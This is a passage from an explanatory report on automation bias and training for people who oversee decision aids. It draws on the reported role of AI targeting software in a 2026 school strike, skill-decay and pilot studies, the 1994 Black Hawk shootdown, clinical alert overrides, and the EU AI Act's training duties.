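The role of AI is much less certain. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The same article quotes retired general David Petraeus, who believes a person made the final decision. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) says the unreleased review lists reliance on Palantir's system among the causes, along with old intelligence and the smaller civilian-harm staff.

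*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans instead. These accounts may not conflict. Maven could have recommended the building because people had failed to update a database, and other people could then have approved the target without checking. Lawfare argues that the problem is the Defense Department, not the presence of AI, and cites a 2021 American strike in Afghanistan that killed ten misidentified civilians. A wrong label in a database could have led to the Minab strike even if officers had drawn up the whole target list by hand.

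### Could better training have prevented it?

None of the reported findings include poor training in the use of AI as a cause, and nobody has shown that better training would have saved the school. "Reliance on Palantir's system" could mean that users trusted it too much, that commanders told them to work through its list quickly, or that too few people were left to check it.

If Maven did recommend the school and an officer accepted it for that reason, the officer made a commission error. The officer may have thought that two sources agreed, since both the database and Maven identified the building as military. Suppose that 1 in 100 old entries of this kind is out of date. If a separate source that is right 95% of the time also identifies the building as military, the chance of a mistake falls to about 1 in 1,900. But if the recommendation simply repeats the database, the chance is still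 1 in 100. Maven's users would therefore benefit from learning to ask where a recommendation came from and to look for evidence that did not come from the same record.

If CNN's sources are right, people ignored correct warnings from the software to check old entries. This is a different problem, under-reliance, and a course in general scepticism about machines could make it worse. People may have learned to dismiss the warnings if most old entries turned out to be correct, just as pilots may respond late to TCAS when its alerts seem unnecessary.

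Whether training would have helped also depends on who ignored the warnings. Practice and feedback might help if individual analysts clicked past them out of habit. But if senior officers decided to skip the checks to save time, the failure came from command, and training analysts would have done little except make them more uncomfortable with the order. An official told Egypt Independent that the failures went back years and involved several layers, so a single remedy is less likely to have been enough.

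System logs could answer some of these questions if they record how long each reviewer spent on a target, whether the reviewer opened a recent image, and how often reviewers rejected sound recommendations. The Berlin researchers measured complacency in much the same way. Without such records, an instructor who is told that reviewers over-rely on AI doesn't know what to change.

### Deciding what appears on the list

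A decision aid can also affect a decision before anyone accepts or rejects its advice by determining which options people see. If software picks 50 targets from 3,000 candidates, an officer with perfect judgment would approve every proper target on the list and remove every school, but would never see the other 2,950 candidates. The list also might not include the options of waiting until night or not striking at all.

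Training people to judge recommendations would not solve this problem, because someone with perfect scores on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance could still choose badly from a poor list.

Several writers on the Iran war make versions of this argument. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgments. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, warns against separating human error from the systems that shape how intelligence reaches people. It concludes that the legal duty to verify targets should include making sure the AI itself is accurate and reliable.

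The former US official Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that they do not address whether more strikes will lead to victory. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) illustrates this gap with the British practice of having a legal adviser consider whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser consider whether they should. A ranked list with a legal justification beside each target helps with the legal question, but it could easily make the question of whether to strike seem settled, since the target is already on the list.

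Commanders have always chosen from lists that somebody else prepared, and human staff also leave things out. But a commander can ask a staff officer why a site is on the list and what the officer considered and dropped. When software has compiled the list from hundreds of sources, there may be nobody who knows. Task & Purpose quotes the retired Air Force general David Deptula as saying that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process and AI that controls it. By that standard, Maven only supports it, but the distinction is hard to draw if the people in charge rarely depart from the list.

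Training could help a little by teaching officers to ask what a list leaves out, much as a good supervisor asks a resident which findings a diagnosis doesn't explain. But the question is only useful if someone has the time and information to answer it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and so don't get them. If a display doesn't show who uses a building during the day, even a well-trained officer may not think to ask, and one who does will have to look elsewhere for the answer.

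Summers wants allied governments to agree which judgments should remain human before they fully integrate these systems. This would be a decision about doctrine, and training could then prepare people to make those judgments. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

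### More AI to check the intelligence

Since the Minab strike, CENTCOM has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope software could compare military records with public services such as Google Maps and flag conflicts for a person to review. Such a check might well have flagged the school, which had been visible online for years.

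The new checks can catch errors in the old database only if the software uses separate evidence, such as recent images or public maps. If the checks work well, reviewers may become complacent and take the lack of an alert to mean that a site is safe to strike. That would be an omission error, which the West Point experiment did not test for.

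## How trained habits last or fade once a system is in use

Most of the experiments described so far tested people within hours or days of training them, but a pilot or a doctor may use the same system for years. Over that time, people lose skills they don't use and develop local habits that differ from the written rules. Daily experience with the system may also contradict their training, and engineers may change the system after its users have learned how it behaves.

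### Skills that people stop using

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on how people lose skills they don't practice. Average scores had fallen by only 0.01 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) immediately after training, but by 1.4 after more than a year without practice. With a typical spread of scores, the average person would then do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished the course.

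Some skills last longer than others. Econlib (2016) quotes figures from the same analysis showing that performance fell by 1.00 standard deviations on tasks requiring accuracy, compared with 0.32 on tasks requiring speed. Performance also fell less on physical tasks than on cognitive ones, by nearly half a standard deviation.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports. People who didn't use a skill lost half of their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13. At that rate, people checked after six months would still have just over half of their gains in accuracy. After a year, they would have between 8% and 28%, depending on whether the loss continued at a steady rate or slowed down.

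These averages are only a rough guide to how often people need retraining. The 2025 analysis covers skills with a physical component, whereas judging a recommendation is mostly mental. Studies of workplace training show a smaller average loss, 0.38 standard deviations, with no clear linear relationship to time. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) argues that definitive answers are still lacking, partly because of weaknesses in how researchers design and analyse studies.

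MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) describes the loss of rarely used skills as especially common in the military, where soldiers may never perform some tasks for real, and in automated systems that rarely require manual skills. Overruling a very reliable aid is a similar skill because it is seldom needed.

### What airline pilots remember

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, and none practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer.

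The 16 pilots' hand flying held up fairly well. During the arrival, they strayed from 8% of assigned speeds with the autopilot on, 23% when steering by hand with the flight director, and 15% with neither. These differences were not statistically significant, but a study this small could miss a moderate effect.

Navigation without the computer was much worse. All but one pilot could still tune a beacon, and all but one could fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But seven were at least two nautical miles off in judging where to abandon the landing, six failed to fly the correct heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot avoided all the errors the researchers counted. The others had mostly failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and plan the next step, tasks the computer normally does for them.

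The experimenters also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the warnings that normally report such failures.

| Faulty instrument | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Strayed off course or altitude, or nearly stalled | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter | 100% | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| One heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 38% | 56% |
| All airspeed indicators | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

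Almost all the pilots noticed the problem, but about a third did not compare the faulty altimeter or heading indicator with the working ones in the same cockpit. All five pilots who skipped this check on the altimeter strayed from their altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who made it. Those seven may have checked too late, or the check may not have shown them which instrument to trust.

Recurrent training did not seem to help. Seven pilots said their training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the other nine on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may practise only a few familiar failures, a problem Hawley and colleagues had also seen in Patriot exercises. However, the groups were too small to rule out a benefit.

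Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flights made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues think these pilots may have stopped following the computer's work and so lost the skill. If so, following the FAA's advice to keep flying the aircraft mentally would also keep pilots in practice. But the researchers tested each pilot only once, so they can't show that anyone had got worse, and weaker navigators may just daydream more.

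### Practical drift and the Black Hawk shootdown

People can remember a rule and still stop following it. Snook, a US Army officer who studied organisations, called one form of this *practical drift*, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Snook developed the idea in a study of an accident on 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard.

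A coalition had closed that airspace to Iraqi aircraft in order to protect the Kurds. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, describe several ways in which the crews' practice differed from their orders:

| Written procedure | What crews did |
|---|---|
| Fighters search the zone before other allied aircraft enter | The helicopters entered first, under an official exception that the fighter pilots did not know about |
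| Aircraft switch to the zone's radio frequency | The helicopters stayed on the frequency for the journey there |
| Aircraft change their identification code from 42 to 52 | The helicopters kept 42 |
| Fighter pilots report unidentified aircraft to the command staff on the radar plane | The F-15 pilots did not report directly to them |

At least two of these departures had practical reasons. The helicopters flew to the same border town so often that commanders exempted them from waiting for the fighters. The operation's commander testified that staying on the other frequency was a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. But the fighter pilots had not heard about the exemption, and almost everyone involved had told them there were no friendly helicopters in the zone.

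The F-15s sent coded queries and got no valid reply except a correct symbol that appeared for about a second. The crew of the radar plane knew that Black Hawks were in the area but didn't say so. Each fighter then made a single pass, and the lead pilot identified the helicopters as Iraqi Hinds. In training, the pilots had seen photographs of Black Hawks taken from the ground, without the extra fuel tanks these two carried. The second pilot said "tally two", meaning only that he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took this as agreement.

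The president of the accident board blamed the missing reply on the helicopters' use of the wrong code. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's auditors, disputes this. The fighters should have received replies to some of their queries whatever code the helicopters were using, and an Air Force analysis could not explain why they didn't.

GAO also reports that officials blamed poor discipline, a harsher explanation than drift, for the F-15 pilots' failure to contact the command staff. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off an interception. The director of operations had then reminded fighter pilots of their duty to report, but the reminder evidently wasn't enough. Commanders needed to enforce the rule if indiscipline was the cause. If it was drift, they needed to find out why people were departing from the rules, and either stop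 them or make sure everyone knew about the departures.

According to testimony that Leveson and colleagues cite, the helicopter pilots complained in October 1993 that fighters were locking radar onto them too often, and asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots. Only after the accident did they get new radios, and commanders also began to list Black Hawk flight times in the daily orders. The F-15 pilots could have learned about the helicopters from earlier listings without extra training.

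### Alerts that doctors learn to ignore

Prescribing software warns doctors when an order might interact with another drug, exceed a safe dose or cause an allergic reaction. Doctors usually override these alerts instead of changing the order. Across 34 studies in Asia, Europe and the United States, clinicians overrode between 55% and 98% of alerts about drug interactions.

Clinicians who override alerts aren't necessarily careless. HealthExec's *JAMIA* describes a review of 487 medication alerts for patients with acute kidney injury. The reviewers judged 391 alerts appropriate and 96 (20%) false. Clinicians initially overrode 400 alerts, so even if these included all the false ones, they overrode at least 304 (78%) of the appropriate ones. Yet the reviewers found most responses appropriate. A doctor can be right to continue a drug even when an alert about its risk is appropriate.

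The share of alert overrides that are appropriate varies with the type of alert and the prescriber. In one analysis, residents were more likely than other prescribers to respond appropriately to allergy alerts, and fellows (doctors in further specialist training) were more likely to respond appropriately to dose alerts. People may follow their training more closely while it is recent, or these groups may treat different patients from other prescribers.

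O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) warn in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* that unjustified overrides put patients at risk. They also found no consistent measure of *alert fatigue*, the failure to respond properly to alerts after seeing too many of them. A high override rate is a poor measure because the alerts may have been useless from the start. A lasting fall in appropriate responses would be better evidence that a trained habit had faded.

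Telling doctors to heed every alert might not work for long. Suppose a doctor gets 20 alerts a day, only one of which should change the order, and needs 15 seconds to consider each. Dismissing them all saves five minutes a day and is the right decision 19 times out of 20. The remaining mistake may do no harm, or may harm a patient weeks later when somebody else is treating them. The doctor therefore often sees that an alert was unnecessary but rarely sees harm from ignoring one. Pilots who respond late to unnecessary TCAS commands may have learned to discount them in the same way.

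Fewer irrelevant alerts might change this, but another lecture would not. One team that reviewed ignored alerts proposed 14 refinements and advised turning off four alerts. It expected these changes to remove 32% of the irrelevant ones. In the example, that would leave about 13 irrelevant alerts a day instead of 19, and the share worth acting on would rise from 5% to only about 7%. Hospitals could also filter alerts by severity or by the patient's laboratory results, two common strategies in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed. But they shouldn't turn off all alerts, because research links prescribing software with such alerts to fewer medication errors.

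An aid that almost never fails can have the opposite effect, because its users learn that checking is a waste of time.

### When the system changes after the course

In the earlier example of blurred images, trainees who kept ignoring the aid after an update did not benefit from the improvement. An update can also leave users worse off than before. Suppose a diagnostic program is used on 900 common cases and 100 rare ones. The old version is right in 97% of the common cases and 60% of the rare ones. Its users have learned to follow it on common cases and trust their own judgment on rare ones, where they are right 85% of the time. An update then makes the program right in 96% of common cases and 95% of rare ones.

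| | Correct with the old version | Correct with the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 933 | 959 |
| Users who still judge rare cases themselves | 958 | 949 |

The program now gets 26 more cases right, but users who keep their old habit get nine fewer right than before. They might not notice, because a difference of nine cases in 1,000 is hard to spot without records.

The Black Hawk shootdown is a documented example of a similar problem, although the change was to radios rather than software. The fighters had new anti-jamming radios, and their pilots could talk to the helicopters only by switching to a different mode. Written orders told them to switch for several types of aircraft with older radios, but left out Black Hawks. The helicopters used a separate frequency, which was meant to deal with this mismatch, but nobody adjusted the fighters' procedures accordingly. A pilot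 who had learned to expect an answer from friendly aircraft could have wrongly taken silence to mean that an aircraft was not friendly.

There seems to be no equally detailed public account of an accident in which people misjudged an updated AI model because of what they had learned about the old one. Such a case could be hard to recognise, since investigators would need to know both the version people had trained on and the version they were using.

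### How the professions keep training up to date

Airlines have the most systematic defences against forgetting, while the armed forces and hospitals vary more.

| | Airline pilots | Military crews | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent checks | Regular simulator checks throughout a career | Vary by service; Israeli Patriot officers who fail a check leave alert duty | Optional AI courses, but no common practical test |
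| Licensing | Six months of inactivity is the limit for instrument flying | Services certify their own crews | A medical licence does not depend on recent practice with a particular aid |
| Incident reporting | Flight recorders, observers and pilots' reports | Inquiries after accidents; a US bill proposes a collection of AI failures and near misses | Software can log overrides |
| Staff rotation | Standard callouts help pilots who have not flown together | The US Army moved Patriot soldiers on before they were fully proficient | Residents' AI training depends largely on their supervisors |
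| Retraining after updates | EASA wants developers to identify new skills that users need | The Army added the 2003 incidents to Patriot exercises, but barely lengthened the courses | No common rule |

The six-month limit that Casner and colleagues describe is meant for pilots who stop flying. An airline pilot who flies every week easily stays within it, but may not have navigated without the computer for years. A better rule would be based on practice of the particular skill.

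Simulator checks are also a weak defence against practical drift, because they show what crews can do rather than what they do on an ordinary day. Airlines can use flight recorders and observers to compare the two. Reports from crews also help, but only if someone acts on them, and nobody did when the helicopter pilots complained.

Rotating crews can spread departures from written orders or help expose them. The crews over northern Iraq were on temporary duty, so newcomers probably learned the local way of working from the people they replaced. But a newcomer who has just read the orders is well placed to notice where practice differs from them. Commanders could ask new arrivals about any differences in their first week, before the local habits seem normal.

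Hospitals can monitor trained habits more easily than airlines can, because a doctor may get several alerts in a day, whereas most pilots go years without a real TCAS command. A hospital could check every few months whether staff were responding appropriately less often, and retrain them only if they were. After an update to the program, the hospital could rerun old cases and show staff which answers had changed.

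### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes some training duties. It distinguishes *providers*, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, from *deployers*, such as hospitals, which use them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, weakened the Act's general duty to train staff and postponed its stricter duties for *high-risk* systems, such as many AI medical devices.

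| Duty | Who must comply | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the development of staff's AI literacy | Now |
| Awareness of automation bias (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | Supply the system in a way that enables overseers to stay aware of the bias | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
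| Competent oversight (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and the later one to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* notes. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) gives August 2028 as the deadline for AI medical devices. This could change again, because the European Commission has proposed making medical device law the main framework for these devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026).

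Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording of Article 4. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They must now support its development, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Lawmakers argued that the old duty was a burden, particularly on smaller companies. Neither version requires a set number of training hours, a test or a refresher course, but the old one at least allowed an inspector to ask whether staff knew enough.

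The duty on automation bias is unusually specific for a law, but providers may find it easy to comply formally without reducing the bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* mentions over-reliance but does not explicitly mention rejecting good advice. A provider might try to comply by adding an on-screen warning, although the word "Verify" made no significant difference in Skitka's experiment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when overseers recognise automation bias or understand a system well enough. Regulators could count how often overseers accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones, as researchers did in the experiments.

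None of the three articles mentions retraining after an update. The Act defines a *substantial modification*, but an update counts as one only if the provider had not planned for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or changes the system's purpose. The update in the worked example might do neither. Still, a hospital whose staff understood only the old version would struggle to show that they had the "necessary" training.

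The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems, report serious incidents and keep automatic logs for at least six months. A hospital would need to keep its logs longer than that to compare doctors' responses with those of a year earlier and find out whether training had lasted.

Aviation is mostly outside the EU AI Act. EU lawmakers intend to add requirements like those in Articles 8 to 15 to aviation law. These would cover awareness of automation bias but not Article 26's duty on deployers. Aviation regulators would still be responsible for regulating airlines' training.

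The EU AI Act does not apply to AI that organisations use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It will require a hospital in the EU to give the people who oversee a high-risk diagnostic system the necessary training, but it places no such duty on an army that uses AI to choose targets.
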